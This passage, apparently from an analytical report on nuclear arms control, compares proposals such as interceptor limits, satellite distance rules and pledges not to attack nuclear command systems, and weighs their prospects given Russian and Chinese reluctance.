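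Péczeli suggests letting Russian observers attend a test of the SM-3, an American interceptor stationed in Europe, and use their own instruments to measure its speed when its motor stops. She expects this to show that the SM-3 is too slow to catch Russia's long-range missiles. The test would not resolve concerns about later versions or about interceptors in space. Bugos suggests that China create a risk-reduction centre linked to the existing American and Russian ones, and that states exchange schedules of cyber exercises.

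Ellison and colleagues recommend that European states limit their own use of AI in military decisions, partly to show China that they want to cooperate. These states could start quickly because the limits need no negotiation. However, European restraint alone would not reassure China about American systems, which concern it more.

Even these modest measures have doubters. In a 2025 study, Péczeli concluded that most proposals for reducing nuclear risks ignored how bad relations had become, and that the conditions for cooperation did not exist. In a 2024 article, she had listed many such measures but also named distrust and a lack of political will as the main obstacles. Her two positions are consistent if the measures are technically sound but governments don't want them. To get around some of this reluctance, she had also proposed following the model of the nuclear security summits of 2010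 to 2016, where each country chose the commitments it was willing to make.

### How the proposals compare

The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above. The last column refers to late 2026.

| Proposal | What it limits | Effect on stability | Can others check it? | Who gives up most | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected submarine zones | Tracking in agreed waters | Helpful for navies that stay near home | Ships and aircraft, yes; underwater drones, poorly | United States | Poor |
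| Pledge not to attack NC3 | Cyber intrusions and other attacks | Large if believed | Missile attacks, yes; intrusions, hardly | States with the best cyber forces | General pledge possible; details unlikely |
| Distance rule for satellites | Close approaches | Moderate, as it gives time to react | Mostly | Roughly equal | Fair, if talks begin |
| Limits on interceptors | Missile defences | Large, especially for small arsenals | Mostly | United States | Very poor |
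| Clause on new weapons | Future systems | Depends on the default | Weapons, often; software and sensors, rarely | Whoever leads in technology | Only as part of a new treaty |
| Technology for warheads | Both | Potentially large | Depends on the technology | Each side in its area of strength | Poor |
| Confidence-building only | Nothing | Modest | Usually little need | China, which values secrecy most | Best |

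The proposals that would most improve stability tend to be the least likely to be adopted, mainly because they would require one country to give up much more than the others. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in February 2026 that unilateral American restraint would leave Russia and China free to build. Limits on interceptors look like unilateral restraint to Washington unless Russia and China give up something comparable.

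Russia says there are no grounds for formal talks. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025) observes that it has become harder to keep arms control separate from other disputes, partly because Moscow has used it to put pressure on American policy. A Pentagon report from late 2025 found that Beijing showed "no appetite" for arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association. Li Bin wrote in 2025, however, that Chinese scholars worry about new technologies causing an unintended nuclear conflict, and that this might be a topic to explore with the United States.

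Chatham House (2026) says talks about space systems could be easier to arrange than arms control talks because governments are still forming their positions. This is plausible for rules about close approaches, but less so for weapons in space, on which the positions of China, Russia and the United States have changed little since 2008.

Péczeli draws a further lesson from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, at which the great powers limited battleships and aircraft carriers. Tight budgets had slowed construction before the treaty, so it partly recorded decisions governments had already made. Competition then moved to smaller ships. By the same logic, a cap on surveillance satellites might push states towards drones.

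She therefore suggests starting with what states have already decided not to do. As of 2024, the United States had ruled out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons and missiles that enter orbit before descending on their targets. A ban on orbital missiles would have a precedent in SALT II, the unratified 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States would give up little under such a ban, but China, which tested a hypersonic weapon that entered orbit in 2021, would probably want something in return.
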